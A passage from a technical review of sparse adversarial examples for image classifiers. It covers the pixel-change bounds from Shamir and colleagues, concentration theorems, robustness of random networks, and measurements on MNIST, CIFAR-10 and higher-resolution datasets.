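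The objection about targeted attacks is weaker than it looks, because in high dimensions a point can be close to many regions at once. In the earlier example with ten classes, aiming for one particular label only raised the budget from 89 to 98 pixels. The other two objections identify real gaps in the bounded-density theorem, and they resemble the reply that image classes fill too little of the cube. Neither affects the error-region theorem when its assumptions hold, because that theorem shows that nearly all of the images themselves are close to an error.

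### Moving between cells with one or two changes

Shamir and colleagues begin their argument with a classifier made of m hyperplanes. A hyperplane is a flat boundary where some weighted sum of the coordinates equals a constant. Each one splits the space in two, so m signs describe which side of every hyperplane a point is on. Points with the same signs form a cell, and the classifier gives each cell a label. Twenty hyperplanes can produce 2²⁰ cells, or about a million.

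The weights of the m hyperplanes can be arranged in a table with one row for each hyperplane and one column for each coordinate. Raising a coordinate changes the m weighted sums in proportion to the entries in its column. If the signs in that column match the signs of the target cell, raising the coordinate far enough gives every sum the right sign, wherever the point started, so one change is enough. In general, k changes are enough if some linear combination of k columns has the target's signs.

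If every weight is random and equally likely to be positive or negative, a column matches a given sign pattern with probability 1/2ᵐ. Changing one coordinate is therefore likely to be enough once n exceeds 2ᵐ, about a million for m = 20. Lowering a coordinate gives the opposite pattern, so half as many coordinates would work nearly as well.

With two changes, the adversary can combine two columns in any proportion, positive or negative. The possible directions form a circle. Each of the m sums changes sign twice around the circle, so the circle passes through 2m sign patterns. The n(n − 1)/2 pairs of columns together give about m·n² patterns, counting repeats. This exceeds 2ᵐ when n is greater than √(2ᵐ/m), or about 229 for m = 20. Shamir and colleagues use n = 250.

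This last step is heuristic, because different pairs can supply the same patterns. If the pairs were independent, they would cover about 70% of the million patterns at n = 250, but in a test with a random table they covered about 35%. The patterns overlap because every pair that includes a given column supplies that column's own pattern and its opposite, and such pairs also repeatedly produce the same 20 patterns that differ from the column's own in a single sign. At n = 250, the argument guarantees a two-coordinate attack for only about a third of the target cells, but coverage rises quickly towards 100% as n grows. Shamir and colleagues assume the same independence for larger k, and estimate that k changes are enough when n exceeds 2^(m/k)/m^((k−1)/k).

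The argument excludes specially constructed exceptions, such as a pair of cells where every coordinate is below 1 in the first and above 2 in the second. An adversary has to change all n coordinates to get from the first cell to the second, but defining those cells takes 2n hyperplanes, far more than 20.

### The same few coordinates, adjusted many times

A neural network can have thousands of internal units, each of which adds a boundary, so counting hyperplanes no longer gives a small number. Shamir and colleagues use a different argument for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. Such a network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so overall it is a piecewise linear map from n coordinates to m scores, one for each class.

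Their algorithm can, for example, turn a picture of a 7 into one that the network treats exactly like a chosen picture of a 3:

- Draw a straight line from the 7 to the 3 and record the network's m scores along it.
- Choose m pixels of the 7 and freeze all the others.
- Near the current picture, an m × m matrix converts changes in the chosen pixels into changes in the scores. Invert it to find the pixel changes that move the scores along the recorded path.
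- Move in that direction until a unit switches on or off, compute the new matrix, and continue with the same m pixels.

If the algorithm reaches the end of the path, the altered 7 has the same scores as the 3. This may take many steps, but they all adjust the same m pixels, so the Hamming distance never exceeds m. The Euclidean distance could still be large.

The algorithm can get trapped at a boundary where a unit switches, because the new matrix may require a move straight back. Changing one extra pixel prevents this by giving the algorithm a choice of directions, which is why the final count is m + 1. The steps may also keep shrinking, so that the algorithm converges partway along the path. Shamir and colleagues did not rule this out, but choosing directions at random eventually got around it in their experiment. For networks, their argument is therefore plausible and supported by an experiment,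 but it is not a complete proof.

A matrix might also have no inverse. Shamir and colleagues consider this extremely unlikely, since a random matrix of real numbers is invertible with probability 1. But a ReLU that is off passes on no information, so the matrix has no inverse if too few of the units that respond to the chosen pixels are on. A designer could exploit this with a network that applies ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) to every pixel and then checks whether the total exceeds n/2. The expression equals x between 0 and 1, 0 for smaller values and 1 for larger ones. This network is piecewise linear and has a single output, so by the argument, two changes should be enough. But changing a single pixel, however large the change, can't move the total by more than 1, so on random black-and-white pictures a typical attack needs on the order of √n changes.

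### Eleven pixels on MNIST

To test the prediction, Shamir and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 units on MNIST, to 95.72% accuracy. They chose the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images and ran the randomised algorithm 1,000 times. Many runs failed, but some completed the path, and changing the same 11 pixels was enough to make the network classify a 7 as any of the other nine digits. In the change from 7 to 3, all ten scores matched the target's to two decimal places. With 10 pixels, the algorithm found no solution.

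The algorithm reproduces all ten scores, but an adversary who only wants an error needs just one wrong score to overtake the right one. The algorithm's failure with 10 pixels therefore does not mean that changing the label takes 11, and the match between 11 pixels and m + 1 is less informative than it appears. The count also grows with the number of classes. For a 224 × 224 image and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the argument allows for about 1,001 changed channel values, well above 388, the approximate square root of the total number of channel values.

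Other classifiers can withstand 11 pixel changes on the same dataset. For example, Box-NN has a median certified radius of 13 pixels on MNIST. It is not piecewise linear, because it only counts the pixels outside a box's limits. Because the images are the same, the comparison supports the broader claim that vulnerability depends on the type of classifier.

### Values outside the valid range

The main weakness of the argument is that it lets every coordinate take any real value, while a stored pixel must lie between 0 and 255. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that, although they need to change fewer pixels than Shafahi and colleagues, the new values may fall outside this range.

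Majority voting on 784 coin flips shows how much the range of allowed values matters. Heads count as 1 and tails as 0, and the classifier checks whether the total is at least 392. Its decision boundary is a single hyperplane, so by the theorem of Shamir and colleagues, changing one entry is always enough if it can take any value. If a string has 420 heads, the adversary can replace one of the 1s with −28, which brings the total down to 391. If only 0 and 1 are allowed, the adversary has to change 29 entries.

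Daniely and Schacham (2020) made this criticism in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. In their example, a linear classifier has inputs between −1 and 1, no weight larger than 1/√n, and a score of at least 1. If the adversary may change only a few coordinates, at least one of them must move by on the order of √n. With 50,176 coordinates, changing just one would mean moving it by at least 224, but the valid range is only 2 wide. If all values must stay in range, each change moves the score by at most 2/√n, so the attack takes at least √n/2 changes, or 112.

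Shamir and colleagues also predicted that training a network on attacked images, called adversarial training, cannot remove sparse adversarial examples, because the network stays piecewise linear with the same number of classes. This prediction, too, depends on pixel values being unlimited. They did not determine how many more pixels an adversary must change if each change has to be smaller.

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) attacked the image classifier ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They let the attack change only a random subset of each picture's channel values, and limited how much each value could change. Success depended almost entirely on this limit multiplied by the share of values in the subset, so an attack on half as many values needed changes twice as large to succeed as often. With the limit held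 constant, success dropped substantially only when the subset held less than about 10% of the values.

A linear score follows the same rule, because each coordinate contributes its weight times the size of its change. If a network fails when every value shifts by 1/255 of the range, an adversary could also fool it by making full-range changes to a random 1/255 of the values, or about 590 of 150,528, provided the rule holds for changes that large. This is a rough extrapolation, since a network may stop behaving linearly long before that. An adversary who chooses the most influential values can change fewer of them, and how many fewer depends on how unevenly influence is spread.

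### One flip or √n flips

The spread of influence alone can make the difference between one change and √n changes, even for a linear classifier. Let the input be n fair coin flips, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, and let the label be the sign of

score = w₁(x₁ − ½) + w₂(x₂ − ½) + … + wₙ(xₙ − ½)

Turning over coin i moves the score by wᵢ. The variance of the score is a quarter of the sum of the squared weights.

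If all weights are 1, this is a majority vote. The score has a standard deviation of √n/2 and is about 0.4√n from zero on average. Each flip moves it by 1, so the adversary needs an average of about 11 flips for 784 coins and about 89 for 50,176. The Hamming-ball error regions described earlier come from classifiers of this kind.

Now suppose the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their squares add up to at most π²/6, so the standard deviation of the score is about 0.64 however many coins there are. Turning over the first coin changes the score by 1. For about 88% of strings, turning over one well-chosen coin changes the label, and two are enough for more than 99%. These percentages are practically the same for 784 coins and for 50,176.

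In an intermediate case, the weights fall off more slowly, in proportion to 1/i^(1/4), and a typical string needs on the order of n^(1/3) flips.

In all these cases, the inputs have the same distribution, the boundary is a single hyperplane, and each label covers about half of the strings. The data, the dimension and piecewise linearity therefore do not determine whether an attack takes one change or √n.

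### Networks with random weights

Before training, a network's weights are random, and mathematicians can calculate how far inputs are from its boundary. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) did this for strings of n bits in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*. They considered very wide ReLU networks with two labels and found that, for long strings, the nearest string with the other label is on average at least

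√(n/(2π·ln n))

flips away. This is 4.3 flips for 784 bits and 27 for 50,176.

The calculation estimates how many strings h flips away from a given string have the opposite label. Suppose the given string's score is z standard deviations from zero. In a very wide random network, nearby strings have strongly correlated scores, so a particular string h flips away has the opposite label with probability at most about exp(−nz²/(8h)). There are roughly exp(½·h·ln n) strings at that distance when h is near √n. The product of these two quantities is the expected number of strings with the opposite label, which stays close to zero until h reaches about (z/2)·√(n/ln n). Averaging over z gives the formula.

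This proves the lower bound, because a tiny expected number means such a string almost never exists. A large expected number does not by itself prove that such a string usually exists, since a few unusual networks could account for all of it. But in simulations of networks with two hidden layers, the average distance had the predicted form, with a constant within 1.5% of the theoretical one.

A linear classifier with normally distributed weights gives the same formula. When the weights have a standard deviation of 1, its score is on average 0.4√n from zero and the largest √n or so of the weights have a size of about √(ln n), so changing the label takes about 0.4√(n / ln n) flips. A random network therefore spreads its influence almost evenly over the bits, and choosing the best ones helps the adversary only by a factor of about √(ln n) compared with a majority vote. Choosing the bits helps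 far more compared with flipping them at random, which in the simulations took about n/3 flips to change the label, or roughly 260 for 784 bits.

The √n scaling holds for real-valued inputs as well as bits. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) proves that the sizes of all changes must add up to at least order √n, up to logarithmic factors, to alter a wide random network's label. The result covers convolutional networks, the usual type for images, and assumes that the network does not shrink the image too much before its final layers. If each pixel has a limited range, the number of changed pixels must also be at least order √n, up to the same factors. Random networks with valid pixel values are therefore close to the equal-weights example, and one-pixel attacks on large images would be unusual.

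Much of the other work on random networks measures Euclidean distance. Daniely and Schacham showed that if each layer is much narrower than the one before, most networks change their label after a move of about 1/√n of the input's length, up to logarithmic factors. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) removed the requirement that layers shrink and attributed the effect to these networks being nearly linear. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, Daniely (2025) used an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove a similar Euclidean result. Its distance bound shrinks as the number of channels at each position grows, so it is weak for colour photographs, which have three channels.

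These Euclidean results do not limit the number of changed pixels, but they hold for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists. Daniely and Schacham consider that case especially important because people perform the same tasks without being fooled. The possibility of a robust classifier is also the best reason to look for a cause in the classifier being attacked.

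### What training changes

Training can spread influence more evenly across inputs or concentrate it. De Palma and colleagues point out that a network trained to output the last bit of a string is always one flip from the other label. They also trained networks on a more realistic task, telling odd digits from even ones in black-and-white MNIST images, and reached an average accuracy of 98.8%. Their attack repeatedly flipped whichever pixel moved the score most towards zero. Changing the label took an average of 10.5 flips for correctly classified test images, 2.3 for misclassified ones and about 4.3 for random strings, the same as for an untrained network.

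Training had therefore moved the boundary away from the real digits but left its distance from random strings about the same. The attack may miss smaller sets of pixel changes, so 10.5 is an upper estimate of the average distance. These networks have a single output, for which the argument of Shamir and colleagues predicts two changed pixels. With pixels restricted to black and white, the attack needed about five times as many, which is still well below √784 = 28.

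De Palma and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary by the total size of the changes. Trained and random networks were about equally robust on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, which has more complicated pictures, training shortened the distance by a factor of about three.

The later *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) suggests why training might bring the boundary close to images. Natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. According to the model, the boundary first moves close to this whole surface and then forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. A short step off the surface is then enough to cross the boundary. In the paper's experiments, attacks confined to an approximation of the surface needed much larger changes than attacks that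 could leave it.

If this is right, training brings the boundary to natural images, which answers the 2019 objection that they might sit deep inside their regions. The paper that introduced the model describes the closeness of boundary and data in concentration arguments as "highly related" to its own. But the model uses Euclidean distance, and a short step off the surface can change every pixel slightly. The number of pixels a sparse attack must change also depends on how much of that step a few pixels can replace while staying within the valid range.

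## Whether image distributions meet the assumptions

The argument from the classifier's geometry makes no assumption about how images are distributed, but the error-region theorem requires a concentrated distribution and the bounded-density theorem requires widely spread classes. Photographs may meet neither condition. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that most base their derivations on simple synthetic distributions, such as uniform or Gaussian ones.

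### When pixels depend on one another

Photographs do not follow a product distribution, but concentration can still hold when pixels are somewhat dependent. In the 1990s, Marton proved concentration in Hamming distance for Markov chains, in which each coordinate depends on the past only through the one before it, as long as the influence of the starting state fades quickly. Samson extended this to other processes in which dependence weakens as coordinates get farther apart. Kontorovich and Ramanan later gave a version for any sequence of dependent coordinates, with a constant Δ that measures how strong the dependence is.

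To find Δ, put the pixels in order, fix every pixel before pixel i, and compare two possible values of pixel i. The choice between them may shift the probabilities of everything from pixel j onwards. Let η(i, j) be the largest such shift, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (completely different outcomes). Then Δ is the largest value, over all i, of

1 + η(i, i+1) + η(i, i+2) + … + η(i, n)

If changing any one of an image's n pixels changes a function by at most 1, the function differs from its mean by b or more with probability at most 2·exp(−b²/(2nΔ²)), where Δ measures the dependence between pixels. Δ is 1 when the pixels are independent, so dependence multiplies the number of pixels an adversary may need to change by Δ, up to a constant factor.

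Suppose a black-and-white picture has 1,024 pixels, and each pixel, read line by line, matches the one before it 95% of the time. Then Δ is about 10. The dependence is weak in the mathematical sense, because Δ stays at about 10 however long the sequence gets, and the number of changes an adversary needs still grows like √n. But at this size, if a classifier is wrong on the 1% of pictures with the most white pixels, an adversary needs about 320 changes to reach 99% risk, compared with 74 if the pixels were independent.

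Photographs are much less likely to meet the condition. Lighting affects every pixel, so a dark first row makes a dark last row more likely. If η stays well above zero across the whole image, Δ grows in proportion to n, and the budget exceeds the number of pixels.

Another problem is that the limit may not shrink as a fraction of the image when resolution rises. Suppose a picture consists of independent square patches, each a single colour and ℓ pixels wide. If each patch counts as a coordinate, the limit for 99% risk at a 1% error rate is 3.03·√(n/ℓ²) patches. Recolouring a patch takes ℓ² pixel changes, so the limit in pixels is 3.03·ℓ·√n. In a higher-resolution photograph of the same scene, each patch contains more pixels, so ℓ grows in proportion to √n and the limit grows in proportion to n.

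Concentration of the whole collection also conflicts with clear gaps between the classes. With ten equally common classes, any five of them make up half of the probability. If the collection were concentrated, almost every picture in the other five would be within a few multiples of √n changes of a picture in the first five. Anyone who thinks cats and dogs are further apart than this would have to apply the error-region theorem to each class separately and show that the pictures within each class are concentrated.

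### Enlarging the digits

Shafahi and colleagues studied the effect of resolution with a thought experiment. They replaced every pixel of an MNIST digit with a square block of identical pixels, which adds dimensions but no information. They proved that if each side of the image becomes k times as long, the Euclidean length of the perturbation that no classifier can withstand also grows by a factor of exactly k. The Euclidean length of the image grows by the same factor, so the enlarged digits are as hard to protect as the originals.

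Their proof turns a classifier for small images into one for large images by averaging each block of pixels. They remark that an analogous result could hold for other distances, including Hamming distance. However, averaging does not work for Hamming distance, because an adversary could alter every average by changing one pixel in each block.

Medians solve this problem. Let b be the smallest budget at which the adversary succeeds against every classifier on at least a chosen share of the original digits, and let B be the corresponding budget for the enlarged digits.

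- B is at most k²·b. Any classifier for enlarged digits also gives a classifier for the originals, which enlarges its input first. An adversary can defeat that classifier with b changes, and each one becomes k² changes after enlargement.
- B is at least k²·b/2. Take a classifier that withstands b − 1 changes on the originals, and let it read the median of each block. All k² pixels in a block start out identical, so an adversary has to change at least half of them to move the median. Defeating this classifier requires altering at least b medians.

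The unavoidable number of changes is therefore between k²·b/2 and k²·b. The number of pixels n also grows by a factor of k², so the number of changes grows in proportion to n instead of √n. Neither the lower nor the upper bound can be improved in general. Suppose each of two classes consists of one picture. If the pictures differ in one pixel, one change is enough to fool any classifier at the original size, and after enlargement it takes k²/2 changes, rounded up. If they differ in two pixels, one change is still enough at the original size, but it takes k² after enlargement.

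Going from 28 by 28 pixels to 224 by 224 makes k equal to 8. If 20 changes are unavoidable at the smaller size, between 640 and 1,280 are unavoidable at the larger one, whereas growth proportional to √n would give only 160. The same construction also improves actual classifiers. Box-NN has a median certified radius of 13 pixels on MNIST. If it read the median of each block, it would certify at least half of the enlarged test digits against 447 changes, because altering 14 medians takes at least 448.

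In real photographs, the pixel values in a block usually differ slightly, so changing one pixel can shift the median to a neighbouring value. A classifier that uses medians would then have to tolerate small shifts in many blocks as well as arbitrary changes in a few. The argument still disproves the general claim that more pixels make sparse adversarial examples harder to avoid. The effect of adding pixels depends on whether they vary independently.

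Shafahi and colleagues also ran experiments, all with Euclidean distance. Ordinary networks became much easier to fool as the images of digits were enlarged. With adversarial training, the length of the perturbations that networks withstood roughly doubled each time the images doubled in width and height, from 28 by 28 pixels to 56 by 56 and then to 112 by 112, as the theorem predicts. So the ordinary networks grew weaker because of how they were trained, since adversarially trained networks did better on the same images.

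Shafahi and colleagues then compared the 56 × 56 digits, which have 3,136 coordinates, with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this partly to the data, because neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 are less strongly correlated and its classes probably have a lower density bound U. But they did not measure U, and CIFAR-10 is also harder to learn.

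### Transferring the result through an image generator

One way to handle the dependence between pixels is to work with independent variables that generate them. An image generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), Alhussein Fawzi, Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi used latent vectors whose numbers are independent and normally distributed. The distribution of these vectors is therefore concentrated under Euclidean distance. If a set of latent vectors has probability one half, at least 99% of all latent vectors lie within a distance of 2.33 of it, in any number of dimensions.

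They also assume that the generator is smooth, meaning that a bound on the distance between two latent vectors gives a bound on the distance between the pictures generated from them. A short move in latent space can take almost any picture across a classifier's boundary, and smoothness ensures that the move changes the picture only a little.

Smoothness fails for Hamming distance. Suppose one latent number controls overall brightness. Moving it even slightly changes every pixel, so the Hamming distance jumps from zero to n. Fawzi and colleagues allow the bound on the picture's movement to stay above zero even for tiny latent moves, so their definition formally covers this case. But the bound is then n, so the result guarantees only that an adversary can succeed by changing the whole picture. Rounding pixel values to 256 levels removes the effect of very small latent moves, but makes little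 difference for moves as long as 2.33.

A version for Hamming distance has to be based on how many latent numbers change. If d independent latent numbers determine the picture and each affects at most s pixels, the error-region theorem applies to the latent vector and gives a limit of 3.03·s·√d pixels for 99% risk at a 1% error rate. This limit works well for the picture made of coloured patches, because each latent number affects only one patch. In a typical neural image generator, nearly every latent number affects the entire image, so s is close to n and the limit is useless.

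### Measuring concentration on real datasets

Another approach is to measure concentration directly from a collection of images. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched all error regions with at least a given probability for the one that expands most slowly. The probability of the expanded region is the lowest adversarial risk possible for a classifier with that error rate.

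Nobody can search every possible region, and a region that fits a finite sample too closely would give a misleading result, so the researchers searched only simple shapes. For L∞ distance, which limits how much each coordinate may change but lets all of them change at once, the error region was everything outside a set of boxes. An algorithm grouped the most densely packed training images into clusters and drew a box around each. For Euclidean distance, the error region was a union of balls. The researchers proved that the best such region approaches the true optimum if the numbers of shapes and images grow together at suitable rates, but their algorithm might not find it.

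Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, used a simpler shape, the half-space. This is one side of a hyperplane, where a weighted sum of the pixel values passes a threshold. Their algorithm takes the weights from the directions in which the images vary most, because a boundary across such a direction has few images close to it.

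They first tested both methods on artificial data with 784 independent, normally distributed coordinates, where the answer is known. For a region with half of the probability and a change of one standard deviation per coordinate, the smallest possible expansion covers 84.13% of the probability. The half-space method gave 84.18%, while every region found with boxes expanded to cover the whole sample. The table shows the results for images under L∞ distance, with changes given as a share of the brightness range.

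| Dataset | Largest change per value | Minimum error rate | Risk found with boxes | Risk found with half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues had an error rate of 12.7% and an adversarial risk of 53.0% for perturbations of up to 8/255. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues found a region with a similar error rate but a much lower risk, 29.2%. On MNIST, the gap was small, with a risk of 10.7% for the network and 8.3% for the region, but the half-space results suggest that the region was far from the best possible. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these datasets.

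The measurements support this conclusion for L∞ distance, but they show only that the half-space region exists, not that anyone can train a classifier with those errors. Such a classifier would be wrong on all images on one side of the boundary and right on all the others, and real classifiers make different mistakes. Zhang and Evans pursued this objection in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), arguing that a realistic limit has to take labels into account. Classifiers tend to err on images that people also find hard to label, so Zhang and Evans restricted the search to regions where the labels are similarly uncertain. Narrowing the search can raise the lowest risk found but cannot lower it, so concentration could explain more of classifiers' vulnerability.

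### What a measurement for Hamming distance would find

The 2019 study measured L∞ and Euclidean distance, and Prescott and colleagues used only L∞ in their experiments. Their formula for the distance to a half-space covers p-norms with p of at least 1, which excludes Hamming distance. In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reviewed attempts to measure concentration and named these two studies and the one by Zhang and Evans. None of this work appears to measure concentration under Hamming distance.

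Such a measurement would be difficult with the boxes or balls of the first study, but it is easy with half-spaces. One can find the fewest changes that push an image across a flat boundary by calculating how far each pixel could move the weighted sum toward the boundary while staying in the valid range, then changing the pixels with the largest effect first.

Average brightness allows a rough estimate without a dataset. Suppose it varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 12% of the full range, which is plausible for a collection that mixes day and night scenes, and that a classifier is wrong only on the brightest 1%. If brightness is roughly normally distributed, a typical photograph is 28 percentage points below the brightness at which errors begin. Turning one of an image's n pixels from black to white raises the average by only 1/n, so the adversary has to change at least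 28% of the pixels, which is 286 pixels in a 32 × 32 image and about 14,000 in a 224 × 224 image. If pixels were independent, the average distance to an error would be at most 49 pixels for the smaller image and 340 for the larger.

The difference comes from lighting that affects all pixels together. If the pixels of a 32 × 32 image were independent and uniform, its average brightness would have a standard deviation of only 0.9% of the range. The share of pixels that must change also stays at 28% as resolution rises, so their number grows in proportion to n. Under this assumption about brightness, photographs are not concentrated as the error-region theorem requires.

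No trained classifier misclassifies exactly the brightest 1% of photographs, so actual errors may still be much closer to most images. A supporter of the first view could apply the theorem to a group of photographs with the same lighting, pose and background, and argue that the remaining variation is more like independent noise. If a classifier makes errors in every such group, most images would then have errors nearby. But nobody has shown that photographs divide into such groups, or that classifiers make errors in nearly all of them.

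### How much of the cube image classes fill

Evidence about the bounded-density theorem comes from Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who estimated the volume of image classes at several resolutions. They used three datasets and shrank the same large images to different sizes, so that the subject stayed the same while the number of dimensions changed:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
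- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 artificial images, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

The rate λ for each class is calculated from the smallest box that contains all its images and has sides along their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. If the box has volume V, then λ = −ln(V)/n. A class that fills the whole cube has λ = 0. For images stored with 256 brightness levels, a class with a single picture has λ = ln 256, or about 5.5.

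| Average λ of the classes | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For VegSeed, this means that an average class at 32 × 32 fits in a box with about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube's volume. A cube with the same volume as the box would have sides of 0.45, falling to 0.05 at 96 × 96. The box around an entire dataset is also small, with λ rising from 0.43 to 2.31 for VegSeed, but the boxes around single classes are smaller at every image size.

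With these values, the Hamming theorem guarantees almost nothing. Under the earlier rule that the threshold is about n√λ, the theorem gives no information about VegSeed at 32 × 32 until the adversary may change about 2,750 of the 3,072 channel values, or about 2,780 for Food-30. Once λ reaches 1, the threshold exceeds n, as it does for ResynthDB at 32 × 32 and for all three datasets at 48 × 48. Counting changes in whole pixels leaves only a third as many coordinates for the same volume, so the theorem then gives no information about any of the datasets at any budget. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the Euclidean theorem.

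### Testing the volume estimate

The box method needs more images than dimensions, because otherwise the box is flat in some directions and has zero volume. A 96 × 96 colour image has 27,648 dimensions, one for each channel value, but a VegSeed class has only 300 photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made at least 30,000 images for each class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. For VegSeed, this meant 100 versions of each photograph. They describe the extra images as a numerical device and do not claim that these images represent the true distribution of the class.

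A small sample can make a class look narrower than it is. A sample of 30,000 images has about ten images per dimension at 32 × 32 but barely more than one at 96 × 96, so some directions will look narrow by chance at the larger size. Random noise, whose true λ is zero, shows roughly how large this effect is. The principal components of noise do not line up with the edges of the cube, so the box sticks out of the cube and has a volume greater than 1. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the variances found in random samples, the method should give noise a λ of about −0.84 at 32 × 32 and −0.48 at 96 × 96. If the images were independent, the shortage of images would therefore explain a rise of about 0.37, whereas VegSeed's λ rose by 2.11.

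But the images are not independent. The 300 originals of a VegSeed class differ from one another in at most 299 directions, so all the measured variation in the remaining dimensions (90% of them at 32 × 32 and 99% at 96 × 96) comes from the artificial alterations. Rotating a photograph of one seed does not produce the texture of another, so the true classes could be considerably wider than measured. The exact values of λ, and how fast they rise with resolution, are therefore uncertain.

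File compression provides a check that does not depend on principal components. Suppose a lossless format stores nearly every image of a class in three-quarters of its original size. With 8 bits per channel value, there are 2⁸ⁿ possible images but only about 2⁶ⁿ files that short. Nearly all of the class therefore lies within a fraction of about 2⁻²ⁿ of all possible images, so λ is at least 2·ln 2, or about 1.39. Formats such as PNG usually shrink photographs by at least a quarter.

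The theorem guarantees something about changes to 10% of the channel values only if λ is below 0.01. No lossless format could then shorten nearly all images of the class by more than about 0.2%. So although the box estimates may be far off, photographs are too compressible for the bounded-density theorem to apply at useful budgets. Compressibility does not measure how far apart the classes are, a question that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable for real images.

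### Attacks at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 networks and found that these classes are vulnerable, which suggests that the theorem is not the only reason for adversarial examples. They combined four architectures with four kinds of training or defence, on three datasets at four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per channel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, the table gives the square root of this figure as a percentage of the brightness range, and the corresponding total Euclidean distance.

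| Dataset | Typical change per value, 64 × 64 | Typical change per value, 400 × 400 | Total distance, 64 × 64 | Total distance, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 2.6% | 0.66% | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 1.8% | 0.75% | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.84% | 0.18% | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The required change per value fell at higher resolution in all three datasets, so the attacks became harder to see. The total distance still increased, by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7. It would have stayed about the same if the images had spread evenly over the cube. If the extra pixels had only repeated existing ones, as in the enlarged digits, a suitable classifier could have made the total distance grow by a factor of 6.25, the same as the sides of the image.

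Targeted attacks also became easier at larger image sizes. On VegSeed, targeted attacks, averaged over the possible labels, needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of an untargeted attack at 64 × 64 and 2.3 times at 400 × 400. The ratio also fell for Food-30, but for ResynthDB it was slightly higher at the largest size than at the smallest.

The data do not force networks to become this much weaker at higher resolution. Suppose a classifier for 256 × 256 images first averages each 4 × 4 block of pixels and then passes the result to a network for 64 × 64 images. Averaging never increases the typical change per value, so the combined classifier is at least as robust by this measure as the small network. Fooling it on VegSeed would take a typical change of about 2.6%, while the most robust network tested at 256 × 256 failed at 0.86%. The combined classifier would usually be less accurate, because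 the networks for smaller images usually made more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Much of the extra vulnerability at higher resolution therefore seems to come from how networks use fine detail.

The experiments do not show whether sparse attacks follow the same trend. In this example, averaging spreads a change in one pixel over its block and reduces it to a sixteenth of its size, but the block still counts as changed under Hamming distance. The protection this gives depends on how sensitive the small network is to faint changes in many blocks.

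## How the bounds compare with the numbers of pixels changed in practice

The three views also differ over why attacks on real image classifiers change so few pixels. For a 32 × 32 image, the error-region theorem guarantees only that half of all images are within about 50 to 60 pixel changes of an error. Yet changing three pixels fools an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on about four images in five.

### Limits and measurements

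With γ set to one half, Talagrand's inequality gives the number of changes that must be enough for half of all inputs, if the coordinates are independent and the error rate is ε:

b = √(n·ln(2/ε))

The sharper formula with two square roots lowers this limit by less than 10% for the classifiers below. For fair coins, where Hamming balls are known to be the worst case, the limit is only Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)·√n/2.

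In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) used an attack that looks for the fewest changes that make a real network mislabel each image. They report the median over all test images. An image that the network already gets wrong counts as zero changes, which matches the definition of adversarial risk. They count channel values, which are the same as pixels for greyscale images.

The table compares these medians with the limits, which are computed from each classifier's error rate. It also includes certified medians. For at least half of the images, changing that many pixels provably cannot fool the classifier. Only classifiers designed to be certified have such proofs.

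| Classifier | Unit | Error rate | Limit, any product distribution | Limit, fair coins | Median found by attacks | Certified median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DDN training | pixels | 1.0% | 65 | 33 | 16 | – |
| MNIST, TRADES training | pixels | 0.5% | 68 | 36 | 9 | – |
| MNIST, randomised ablation | pixels | about 3% | 57 | 26 | 31 | 8 |
| MNIST, Box-NN | pixels | – | – | – | – | 13 |
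| CIFAR-10, standard training | channel values | 5.2% | 106 | 45 | 5 | – |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | channel values | 10.3% | 95 | 35 | 11 | – |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks | channel values | 13% | 92 | 31 | 32 | – |
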